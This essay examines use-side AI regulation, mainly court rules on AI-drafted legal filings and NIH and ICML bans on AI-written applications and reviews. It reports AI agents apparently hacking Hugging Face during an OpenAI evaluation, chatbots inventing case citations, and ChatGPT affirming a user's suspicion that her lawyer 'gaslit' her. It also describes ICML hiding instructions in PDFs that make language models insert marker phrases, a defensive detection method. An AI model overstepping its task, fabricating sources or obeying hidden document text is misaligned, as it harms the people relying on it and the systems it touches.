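# Regulating AI at the Point of Use Rather Than Development

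## What it means to regulate the use of AI

Regulating AI at the point of use means writing rules for the people and organisations that use AI products. Some laws of this kind require political campaigns to label synthetic videos or forbid police forces to use facial recognition. Other AI laws apply to the companies that build the models, requiring them, for example, to test a model before release or report accidents afterwards.

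An American insurance case shows how many people can handle a model's output before it causes trouble. In April 2025 Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom a federal court had appointed to settle a dispute over documents in *Lacey v. State Farm*, received a ten-page brief from the plaintiff's lawyers. He was interested enough in the cases it cited to look them up, and he could not find some of them. Three weeks later, in a sanctions order for the Central District of California (C.D. Cal., 2025), Wilner found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the cases did not exist.

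A partner at the law firm Ellis George had prepared an outline with three AI tools, CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google's Gemini. He emailed it to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning the tools, and they added its citations to the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. When Wilner queried two cases, the lawyers removed them but sent the brief back with about half a dozen other errors. Wilner struck the briefs, refused the plaintiff's request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay a total of $31,100, but he penalised no individual lawyer.

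In principle the law could have reached further back: to Google, which trained Gemini, or to Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel and Westlaw.

### The chain of actors

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a chain that starts with the developer, which trains a model. One or more firms then adapt the model for a particular purpose. A user produces output with it, and a recipient is affected by that output without having helped produce it. In the Lacey case, the recipients were Wilner and the opposing insurer, as well as the lawyers' own client, who lost her motion.

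Each party knows something the others do not. The developer knows a model's general weaknesses, including its tendency to invent sources, but cannot know that a lawyer in Los Angeles is about to rely on it. The maker of a legal research tool knows its customers' work and can design around the weakness. A law firm controls training and access. K&L Gates had blocked its staff from using CoCounsel without special training, but AI-written material still reached it in an email from another firm. The lawyer knows what the text is for and can look up a case in minutes, but cannot see how the tool produced its answer. The Ellis George partner swore that he could not tell whether a tool had returned false information or he had miscopied his notes.

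Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on any one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. A competing approach comes from accident law, where liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, apply this principle along the whole chain. For a case like Lacey, they suggest that developers and deployers may be best placed to prevent hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but they also hold that a lawyer must verify citations whatever tool supplied them. These positions are compatible because a developer can make invented cases less common for every customer at once, while only the lawyer can stop a particular one from reaching a judge.

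A suit in a federal court in Illinois tests whether a developer can be liable for its users' filings. According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, the insurer Nippon Life alleges that a woman who had settled a disability claim uploaded her lawyer's letters to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT answered yes. She dismissed her lawyers and, the insurer alleges, used ChatGPT to produce two lawsuits with more than 60 filings, one of which contained a fabricated citation. Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, abetting an abuse of the courts and practising law without a licence. OpenAI replies that software cannot have the knowledge or intent these claims require. It also argues that the complaint should be against the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America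 v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) attributes the failure to the product's design, which had no way to refuse once legal information became legal advice. The licensing law exempts people who represent themselves, so the woman could lawfully write her own filings, but a friend without a licence who wrote them for her would have broken the law. The case was still pending in October 2026.

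European law gives the roles fixed names. Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. On these definitions a company that sells a legal research tool is a provider even if another company trained the model inside it, and a law firm that subscribes is a deployer. Somebody who asks a chatbot for holiday ideas is neither. (Reed and colleagues use "deployer" differently, for the firm in the middle that adapts a model. The Act's sense is the more useful one for laws about use.)

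### Kinds of rule

A use-side rule is a legal duty or ban that applies to deployers or end users because of how they use AI. End users are the individuals who prompt a system or publish its output. A developer-side rule applies to whoever builds or releases a model, regardless of how anyone later uses it. Use-side rules come in four main kinds.

| Kind | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Do not use AI for this purpose | Several American cities forbid their police to use facial recognition |
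| Disclosure duty | Tell people about the use of AI | Some US states require a disclaimer on deceptive AI-made campaign material |
| Verification duty | Check the result and vouch for it | A lawyer must confirm that every cited case exists |
| Duty of care or explanation | Supervise the system, or account for its part in a decision | The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them |

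The Act calls AI systems in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit "high-risk". Article 26 gives their deployers further duties: to follow the developer's instructions, look after the quality of the data they feed in, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend it if risks emerge. Reed and colleagues point out that most of these are obligations of care, and only the duty to suspend is absolute. The deployer must guarantee that monitoring exists, but not that nobody will come to harm.

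The verification duty fits awkwardly in the list because its most common form predates AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one of the rules Wilner applied, a lawyer who presents a paper to a court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments. Rule 11 is a technology-neutral law, meaning that it targets a harm and applies whether or not anyone used AI.

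Courts can sanction lawyers for fabrications in a brief without deciding where they came from. A California appeal court did so in December 2025, when it fined a Los Angeles lawyer $7,500. Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) quotes the justices as saying that "the signatory attorney is responsible for the content of the brief". Two months later a federal judge in Kansas held that all five lawyers who had signed a set of defective filings had broken Rule 11, as Thyagarajan reported for the legal news site Bar and Bench. Penalties can still vary with fault. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a Delaware magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach over invented authorities but fined only two, because the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

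Technology-neutral law covers only conduct that was already illegal, so it leaves gaps where AI makes new kinds of harm possible. Curl and Rozenshtein would reserve AI-specific duties for those gaps, and their leading example is AI-generated sexual images of real people. A disclosure duty goes further and covers conduct that may do no harm. If a court requires lawyers to declare their use of AI, a lawyer who fails to do so breaks the rule even if the brief has no errors.

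### Cases on the border

The line between use and development is clear enough when one company trains a model and another buys access to it, but less clear in other arrangements.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents, found that the usual definitions leave the boundary between a model and a system vague. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus everything around it, including the interface. By that test, a hospital changes the model if it fine-tunes another company's model by training it further on the hospital's patient notes, but changes only the system if it adds new standing instructions or an output filter. The distinction can determine who is criminally liable. A Chinese court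 convicted the developers of the AlienChat app of producing obscene material, and it put the fault on them rather than on the underlying model because components of their own system had drawn the material out. It is sensible to attach each duty to an act, so that a hospital that fine-tunes a model answers as a developer for what its training changed and as a deployer for what its doctors do with the result.

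A developer may also run its own model without selling it. Kalish describes an incident, which OpenAI itself has reported, in which a swarm of the company's AI agents (programs that independently pursue a goal through many steps) hacked into another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. OpenAI was both the developer and the user. A use-side rule could cover such a case if it applied to anyone who operates an AI system, but most use-side rules apply to a particular setting, such as a courtroom or a hiring process, and an internal test falls outside all of them. It is also uncertain whether ordinary hacking laws would apply, since they generally require a person who meant to break in.

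Watermarks raise the opposite difficulty, because the duty falls on developers but is meant to help people who later publish or see a file. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of generative models to provide watermarking and provenance tools, which attach a record of origin to a file so that these people can know what it is. This is still a developer-side rule, because the developer owes the duty however the file is used. A law requiring the person who posts a picture to label it would be a use-side rule. The two kinds of rule depend on each other in practice, since a publisher cannot pass on a mark that the software never made. Curl and Rozenshtein note that determined users can strip out watermarks and that some open-source models never apply them.

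The hardest case is an autonomous agent that acts while its user is absent. Reed and colleagues explain that the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, which may include making payments or recruiting other agents. A duty to verify the agent's output does little here, because nobody reads the output before it takes effect.

Lawmakers and regulators have so far mostly refused to let users escape responsibility by blaming an AI system. A 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Data protection authorities in Europe take a similar view. When the Dutch tax authority defended a discriminatory fraud-scoring system on the ground that no human had decided to discriminate, the Dutch regulator rejected the argument. Reed and colleagues doubt that this settles the matter, because regulation assumes that somebody could foresee and control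 the risk, and AI agents weaken both assumptions. They also see an incentive for firms to monitor their agents less, since close monitoring produces evidence for a firm's own liability, while a firm that barely monitors can plead ignorance. They would keep the user primarily responsible and also hold developers and integrators responsible according to what each contributed. This concedes that a rule on users alone would cover only part of what went wrong.

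### The claim for regulating use alone

Supporters of regulating the use of AI rather than its development argue that a general-purpose model is a tool with many lawful applications, and that the user decides whether to use it harmfully. They want the law to punish harmful uses, under existing statutes where those suffice, and to let companies train and release models without special duties. Critics reply that rules on users act too late to prevent some harms. A federal proposal in the United States would use the distinction between use and development to limit what states may regulate.

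Whether rules on the use of AI work as claimed is largely a practical question that depends on whom they bind, how people discover breaches, how often authorities enforce them, and what lawful conduct they deter.

The answers for Rule 11 are fairly good. It binds whoever signs the filing. Wilner discovered the breach in *Lacey* by looking up a case, as judges routinely do, and few other uses of AI have a reader with both the motive and the means to check the output. Enforcement is also frequent. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 225 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026. That number probably matters more than the size of any one penalty, since the deterrence research that Curl and Rozenshtein cite finds that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity.

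It is harder to judge whether regulating the use of AI deters people from using it lawfully. Wilner, in the Central District of California, wrote that no reasonably competent lawyer should hand research and writing over to AI, "particularly without any attempt to verify" it. A cautious lawyer could take that as advice to avoid AI entirely, although a K&L Gates partner had told Wilner that clients increasingly demand familiarity with it. Curl and Rozenshtein expect harsh or vague liability for users to cause similar caution elsewhere, with journalists no longer probing models for bias and small businesses giving up useful automation because they cannot tell what is legal.

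## Court rules on filings written with AI

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Rule 11 already made American lawyers responsible for their citations. Judges who have written AI rules since then have added to that duty, and they disagree about whether the additions were necessary.

### From *Mata* to the standing orders

Courts began writing rules on AI-assisted filings after *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in the federal trial court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata had sued the airline over a knee injury, and in March 2023 his lawyers filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz, who researched the brief, had used ChatGPT to find cases. Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find the decisions, and when Judge Kevin Castel asked for copies, Mata's lawyers submitted opinions that ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Castel fined Schwartz, the colleague who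 had signed the brief and their firm a combined $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but wrote that existing rules already gave lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings.

Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, had issued a standing order a few weeks earlier, after the story reached the press. A standing order is a set of instructions for every case before a particular judge. Starr's order required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI's text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database.

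Other judges borrowed the idea and often the wording. In a survey of these orders for the Drug and Device Law blog, the lawyer Michelle Yeary quotes one by Matthew Kacsmaryk, another federal judge in northern Texas, who wrote that AI platforms have many uses in the law but that "legal briefing is not one of them." A party who disagrees may ask permission to use AI and explain why. Rolando Olvera, a federal judge in southern Texas, requires a certificate at the start of a case, worded almost the same as Starr's. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) found that individual judges in New York were issuing their own orders on disclosure and certification, and that neither the state nor any of its districts had a common rule on disclosure.

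In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had used no generative AI to draft it or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, including the citations and legal analysis. Most of the lawyers who commented opposed the idea, arguing that existing rules already covered false citations and that a special certificate would make people wary of a lawful tool. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024 without giving detailed reasons, but it reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings for accuracy and that using AI would not excuse a failure to do so.

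According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, federal judiciary officials are close to shelving their work on national AI rules, which has met with worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI.

### Bans

A few judges forbid AI outright. Michael Newman, a federal judge in southern Ohio, bars the use of any AI in preparing a filing. Yeary lists the possible penalties as striking the document, financial sanctions, contempt and dismissal of the case. Christopher Boyko, in the north of the state, has the same rule. In Chicago, Sharon Johnson Coleman prohibits parties from drafting memoranda with AI or citing it as authority. The Western District of North Carolina has an order covering the whole district, which requires each filing to include a certificate that nobody used AI in the research for it and that a lawyer or paralegal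 has checked every statement and citation.

These bans have exceptions, which cover more AI use as the exempted products add AI features. Newman allows information gathered through legal search engines, internet search engines and Microsoft's office programs, all of which now contain generative AI. The Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts' *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025), written for New York's courts, mentions that Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which works much like ChatGPT, came with the court system's existing Microsoft package. A lawyer in Ohio could argue that a Copilot answer falls within Newman's exception. North Carolina's order exempts AI embedded in traditional legal research tools, which would arguably have let the Ellis George partner in *Lacey* use two of the three tools behind that brief.

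The bans also burden people without lawyers more. A law firm that gives up AI still has associates and a research subscription, but someone fighting an eviction alone may have no other help with drafting. The New York committee found that complete bans are rare.

### Disclosure

The Northern District of Texas, a trial court within the Fifth Circuit, has the clearest disclosure rule. Under Local Civil Rule 7.2(f), a party that uses generative AI to prepare a brief must disclose this on the first page, under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence". The judge may then require the party to identify which parts were prepared with AI. A party that files a brief without the disclosure certifies that it used no generative AI, so omitting a required disclosure can amount to a false statement to the court.

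Some judges require more than disclosure. In Manhattan, Vernon Broderick requires parties to disclose the use of generative AI and certify that they have independently verified its output. John Cronan, in the same court, wants a detailed description of how they verified it. Peter Kang, a magistrate judge in northern California, tells parties to name the tools in the filing's title or caption, in a table before the text, or in a separate notice, and to keep a record of which passages the tools wrote. They must also keep their prompts, to protect confidential material.

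The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign the certificate. This addresses a problem most other standing orders miss, which is that a lawyer may not know a co-drafter used AI. Each signer certifies that a human has reviewed any AI-drafted language, even if someone later edited it, and that the citations refer to real authorities. The order also supplies sample wording for lawyers who used no AI. In *Lacey*, nobody had told K&L Gates about the AI tools, so its lawyers could have honestly sworn under an ordinary disclosure rule that they had used none. Under the Colorado order, the Ellis George partner would also have had to sign, and would have had to either disclose the tools or lie.

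Supporters of disclosure can point out that a notice helps a busy judge decide which briefs to check first and makes a lawyer think before signing. Yeary adds a third benefit, mainly for opposing parties, who can use the certificates to challenge a brief and file Rule 11 motions of their own. But this means an honest notice can invite a fight over a brief that contains no errors, and experiments have found that readers trust work less once its author admits to using AI.

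It is also hard to say what lawyers must disclose. As the New York committee pointed out, software firms are building AI into the programs that lawyers and court staff use every day. A lawyer who accepts a sentence suggested by a word processor, or reads the AI summary above search results, may or may not have prepared a brief "using" generative AI. Cautious lawyers will disclose every time, and judges will learn nothing from a notice that appears on every brief.

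Some legislators still support requiring lawyers and litigants to disclose their use of AI. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* examines a bill before the New York legislature, A.8546, that would require an affidavit with any court paper drafted with the help of generative AI. The state's courts have taken the opposite position on disclosure.

### Verification, whatever the tool

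In early 2026 several of Florida's judicial circuits (the regional divisions of its trial courts), including those for Broward and Miami-Dade counties, ordered people to disclose the use of AI in filings and certify the filings' accuracy. On 28 May the Supreme Court of Florida (2026) replaced these orders with one statewide rule. It called the local orders reasonable but objected to requirements that varied across the state. From 15 June no Florida court could impose its own disclosure or certification requirement about AI, whether by formal order or by a judge's informal practice. Courts may still warn the public about AI's pitfalls and regulate their own staff. Within days the Eighteenth Judicial Circuit's *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026) withdrew the order that circuit had adopted earlier in the year.

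Under a new Florida rule, anyone who signs a court filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule does not mention AI, and it applies equally to lawyers and to people representing themselves. After notice and a hearing, a judge may respond to a breach with a reprimand, contempt, costs, attorneys' fees, striking the document or dismissing the case.

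Florida's new clause on citations is stricter than Rule 11 in the federal courts, which requires the lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry. A Florida signer whose cited case does not exist has made an incorrect representation, however careful the research was. Signers also represent that there are good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", and the citation clause has no such qualification. Judges still have discretion over sanctions and may impose none.

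The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, developed its rule through its own cases. In September 2025, the Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel (2025) issued a general order stating that generative AI platforms do not offer the accuracy that legal writing requires. In December, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2025) decided *Moore v. City of Del City*, an employment case brought by a woman without a lawyer. According to CaseMine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*, her brief cited eleven cases that did not exist and misrepresented others. The court ruled against her on the law and, in the alternative, dismissed the appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. It also ordered her to include a statement about AI, made under penalty of perjury, in any future filing there.

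Two months later, in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, the court ordered a lawyer to pay the airline $1,000 for having to answer fake citations and sent its order to regulators in Maryland, where she is licensed, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Judge Hartz called her conduct reckless because of her "complete failure" to confirm that the cases existed, that they supported her points and that she had quoted them accurately.

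On 20 November 2026 the Tenth Circuit posted a general rule that Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes as the first by a federal appeals court to require human review of filings that use AI. Henderson reports that the required certificate covers all cited authorities and quotations, and that the rule also applies to people without lawyers. From the start of 2027 the court may treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, affirm the decision under appeal or dismiss the appeal. It may also fine the filer or make them pay some of the opponent's legal fees. Losing the issue is often a worse penalty than a fine, and it falls on the client.

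Connecticut's state judges adopted a narrower rule in 2026. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, lawyers and self-represented filers must independently verify every citation, legal authority and piece of evidence that a generative AI tool produces, or face sanctions that can end the case.

### New York: full responsibility and no disclosure

New York's courts considered and rejected a duty to disclose AI use. The court system's committee preferred a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026). Under existing state rules, signing a court paper certifies that it contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument, and judges can sanction signers who violate these rules.

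The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) turned the advice into Part 161 of the court rules, in force since 1 June. It states that courts should not prohibit the use of AI to prepare papers or require anyone to disclose it, because the duties on people who file papers apply to every submission, whether or not they used AI. Judges may still set an AI rule, and the order encourages those who do to adopt a model text. Under that text, anyone who uses an AI tool must understand its limitations, review the paper carefully and make sure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The signature on the paper certifies that the review took place.

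Part 161 does less than Florida's rule to make court requirements uniform, because it only discourages the local variations that Florida forbids. New York judges can also still ask whether a lawyer used AI when a particular citation looks invented.

On 26 October 2026 the same committee published a guide for lawyers on the risks of preparing court papers with AI. *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, summarises its advice. Lawyers should check all AI output in an established database such as Westlaw or Lexis, look for hidden bias or inappropriate wording, and keep a written record of the checking. Chief Administrative Judge Joseph Zayas stressed that lawyers remain fully responsible for the accuracy of what they file. The written record helps a careful lawyer explain an error. It also gives the court much of the information that Judge Cronan's order requires in every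 filing, but only after an error is found.

Two test cases bring out the difference between the designs.

| Rule | AI drafts an accurate brief and the lawyer does not mention it | A lawyer working without AI cites a case that does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Ban (Judge Newman, Ohio) | Breach | No breach of the ban |
| Disclosure (Northern District of Texas) | Breach | No breach of the disclosure rule |
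| Verification (Florida) | No breach | Breach |
| Responsibility without disclosure (New York) | No breach | No breach of the AI model rule, but the older signing rules apply |

Rule 11 still applies in the Ohio and Texas courts to filings that cite invented cases, so the special rules there add liability only in the situation shown in the first column.

### What a court can prove

A judge can confirm within minutes that a cited case does not exist, using public sources and without the lawyer's cooperation. Opposing counsel can do the same and usually want to, as Avianca's lawyers did. Software is making these checks faster. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps a database of court decisions on AI hallucinations, has built an automated reference checker called PelAIkan. It found at least two hallucinations in the plaintiff's brief in *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas case from January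 2026 in which the court had not settled whether the brief contained any.

It is hard to prove that somebody used AI to write a filing. An accurate paragraph contains nothing that reliably shows who or what wrote it, and detectors make too many mistakes to support a penalty. The best evidence would be the lawyer's prompts and drafts, but the lawyer can resist handing them over on the ground that they are confidential work on the case. Courts therefore rely on admissions and inference, and they infer AI use mostly from false citations. Charlotin's database has a field for the AI tool involved in each ruling. Among the 50 most recent rulings in a version from early 2026, the field read "Implied" for 44 and "Unidentified" for three. It named a product for the other three, and one of those products was Bloomberg Law.

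A disclosure rule catches few people whom a verification rule would miss. A lawyer who hides the use of AI but checks the citations is almost never found out, while one who hides it and doesn't check has already broken Rule 11, so the missing notice adds a second charge. Meanwhile, honest lawyers bear the burden of disclosing. This argument is weaker where a court also requires records, as Judge Kang does, because a judge with a reason to ask can compare the certificate with the prompts. It is also weaker for people who have already been caught. Moore's sworn statement lets the Tenth Circuit punish her for a lie, which a fine for the first brief could not do.

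It is harder to prove that a lawyer failed to verify a citation when the court must check more than whether the case exists. A court can check a quotation by opening the opinion, but lawyers can honestly disagree about whether a case supports the point for which it is cited, and stretched readings are too common for courts to punish them all. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" does not settle how far the duty goes, while Judge Hartz's version in *Amarsingh* explicitly includes what a case stands for. Invented cases, the easiest errors to prove, have been the most common so far, appearing in 47 of those 50 rulings, while 17 recorded a misrepresented source.

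A false citation also does not prove carelessness. In *Gharavi v. Google*, another of the 50 cases, a lawyer's declaration cited a Wisconsin criminal case that did not exist. The lawyer had relied on Bloomberg Law. The court found the mistake inadvertent and refused sanctions because nobody had been reckless or acted in bad faith. In the same circumstances, a Florida judge applying the new rule would have to find a breach and then decide whether to act on it.

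### The enforcement record

Charlotin's database is the most widely used record of enforcement. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It held 912 cases from around the world when its newest entry was dated 23 January 2026. The latest 50, dated 9 to 23 January, show who gets caught and what happens next, though they are a small sample and predate the statewide rules in Florida and New York.

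American courts made 44 of the 50 rulings. People representing themselves made the filings in 28 cases, lawyers in 21 and a prosecutor in one. The most common outcome was a warning, which courts gave in 21 cases. Only five cases ended with a fine or an order to pay costs, and the amounts were modest, including $7,000 in a pair of Florida cases, $500 in California and 3,000 shekels in Israel.

Courts warned 16 of the 28 self-represented parties and 5 of the 21 lawyers. Lawyers were more likely to face professional consequences. Judges referred two of them to the bar and ordered others to tell their clients or staff what had happened. The lawyer who paid $7,000 also had to speak to bar associations or law students about the experience. In *Mavy v. Commissioner*, an Arizona social security case, the court reversed all of a magistrate judge's sanctions but restored two on other grounds, striking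 the brief and revoking an out-of-district lawyer's permission to appear there.

People who represent themselves can also face serious consequences. A magistrate judge in Texas recommended permanently dismissing *Peters v. Banner Health* after a plaintiff who had used ChatGPT cited an invented case. Ropes & Gray records a November 2025 Colorado ruling in *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending* that plaintiffs without a lawyer had broken Rule 11 with "hallucinated citations", although they said they had acted in good faith. Self-represented people's ignorance is more excusable than a lawyer's, and a fine does little to deter someone who cannot pay it, but dismissal can end a valid claim.

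Large penalties are unusual, though they make the news. The $31,100 that Wilner ordered in *Lacey* is more than four times the largest penalty in the January sample. Yeary calls modest fines "wholly insufficient" and wants harsher ones, but the deterrence research mentioned earlier suggests that the chance of being caught matters more than the severity of the penalty.

The database omits a good deal, which makes its count too low. Charlotin excludes cases in which one party merely accused another of hallucinating, and does not try to count every fake citation. Bad briefs do not appear if the lawyer withdraws them before the judge rules, or if neither the opponent nor the judge notices the problem. Some judges ignore a fake case and decide the dispute without mentioning it, and others write rulings that no database picks up. However, the list also includes a few decisions in which AI use was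 only alleged, and the same dispute can appear more than once. Two of the 50 entries are marked "(2)" because an earlier ruling in the same case is already listed. The figures are a reasonable guide to how courts respond, but a poor guide to how often lawyers and litigants file false citations.

### The rise and the reported fall

On 1 July 2025 the French news site Next reported that Charlotin had found 160 cases since 2023. About seven months later the total was 912. Part of that increase came from publicity, since readers send in cases and the database had become well known, but the rest was a real rise in cases. Courts were ruling on more than three new cases a day in January 2026. UIC Law Library counted more than 225 cases in American federal courts in the first three months of the year, or about two and a half a day.

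In November 2026, Henderson reported that the number of new cases in Charlotin's database had fallen worldwide during the year. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a database's total keeps rising even when fewer new cases arrive each month. Rulings also come months after the briefs they concern, so a busy first quarter reflects what people filed in 2025. Henderson gives no monthly figures, so it is unclear how large the fall was or when it began.

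Charlotin attributes it to greater awareness of hallucinations and to better models. Court rules are another possible cause, but their timing makes them a weak explanation. Florida's rule and New York's Part 161 took effect in June 2026, too late to prevent many of the filings that courts ruled on during the year, and the Tenth Circuit's rule has not yet taken effect. The standing orders are older, but many were in force while the total rose from 160 to 912, so they cannot have been enough on their own, though they may have kept the number from rising faster.

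The effects of awareness and better models are harder to separate. Sanctions raise awareness through the legal press and through the policies that insurers and law firms write in response, but this mainly affects lawyers. A tenant or dismissed employee who files one lawsuit in a lifetime is unlikely to read a standing order or the trade press, and self-represented litigants like these made up more than half the cases in January. If the total has fallen substantially, their numbers have probably fallen too, more likely because of better models, which reach everyone who uses a chatbot. Charlotin's entries record whether a lawyer or a self-represented party made the error, so this explanation can be tested. A fall among lawyers alone would suggest that awareness and sanctions were the cause, while a similar fall in both groups would suggest better models.

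Better tools may also make people less careful. A lawyer who has checked two hundred AI citations and found them all correct has less reason to check the next one, which leaves the opponent or the judge to catch any error. Errors still appear in filings. Dickerson (2026), in *Justices ask lawyer about ‘significant errors’ in AI filing*, reports that the justices of West Virginia's highest court confronted a lawyer over misquotations and "fabricated" syllabus points, which are the court's official statements of the law.

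## Bans on AI-written grant applications and peer reviews, and the detectors behind them

A funding agency that refuses AI-written applications has a harder job than a judge who doubts a citation. The judge can look the citation up, but the agency has to determine how someone wrote the text, and the finished text may show little sign of that. The leading American example of such a ban is a rule of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research.

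### The NIH notice

In July 2025, NIH issued policy notice NOT-OD-25-132, which applies to applications due from 25 September (NIH, 2025). Under the notice, NIH does not treat applications that are "substantially developed by AI", or that contain sections that are, as applicants' original ideas, and will not consider them. It will also accept no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project.

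Both rules respond to the volume of applications. NIH had evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. Three reviewers each write a critique of every application, so 40 applications require 120 critiques, and NIH forbids reviewers to use generative AI for this work. But according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024.

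The notice does not define "substantially developed". It allows AI "for limited aspects or in specific circumstances" and leaves the rest to the applicant's judgement. In May 2026, NIH (2026) and the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, gave examples. Researchers may use AI to edit or polish text where their institution and funder allow it, and they should describe how they used it. Generating a whole application with AI may amount to misconduct if the result contains incorrect, misleading or copied information. Much ordinary use falls between these examples. A scientist who gives a chatbot two pages of rough notes and gets back a finished background section has supplied the ideas but not the prose, and neither document settles whether AI "substantially developed" that section.

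If NIH detects AI use before an award, it declines to consider the application. If it detects AI use afterwards, it may refer the case to ORI and at the same time disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant. Research misconduct generally means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so drafting with AI is not in itself misconduct. The May 2026 examples therefore concern invented data, nonexistent references, altered images and copied text. These were already offences before chatbots, much as false citations already broke Rule 11, so the main new part of the rule is the refusal to consider an application.

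NIH told applicants that it would keep using "the latest technology in detection of AI-generated content". It named no product, published no error rate and set out no way to contest a finding. Ten months later its staff reported that they had "occasionally observed challenges" with AI that affected research integrity, but did not say how many applications NIH had refused or how many investigators it had referred to ORI. ORI is still writing its guidance on appropriate use. The rule has not changed. UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, updated in June 2026, lists both parts as in effect and requires each principal investigator to certify that AI did not substantially develop the application. Like the certificates that some courts require, this allows the authorities to punish a false statement, but only after somebody has shown that AI wrote the text.

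Researchers have a reason to risk using AI in grant applications despite the bans. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained confidential grant proposals from two large American universities and estimated how much of each abstract AI had modified. Among proposals by the same researcher, those at the 75th percentile of AI involvement were about four percentage points more likely to win NIH funding than those at the 25th. The study found no such link at the National Science Foundation (NSF).

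Qian and colleagues' results also partly support NIH's concern about originality. At both agencies, proposals with more AI involvement were more similar to work the agency had recently funded. When the researchers had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, this similarity hardly changed, which suggests that the difference lay in the ideas rather than the wording. The finding is only a correlation, however, and researchers may turn to AI for their more conventional projects. Most of the proposals also predate the ban, so the study cannot show whether the ban changed anyone's behaviour.

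### Hidden marks at ICML

The best measurements of enforcement come from a private rule at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main AI research conferences. ICML set two policies for reviewers of its 2026 papers. Policy A forbade reviewers from using large language models, while Policy B let them use the models to understand a paper and polish a review. The organisers assigned Policy A only to people who had chosen it or said either policy was acceptable.

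*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then checked. They compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to human readers, that told any language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would submit the two phrases without noticing. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion.

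ICML's organisers found AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They deleted these reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of each one's reviews showed signs of AI use. ICML expects authors to review in return for having their own papers considered, and 398 of the 506 were reviewing on those terms. The organisers rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions, regardless of the papers' merit and even when co-authors had followed the rules.

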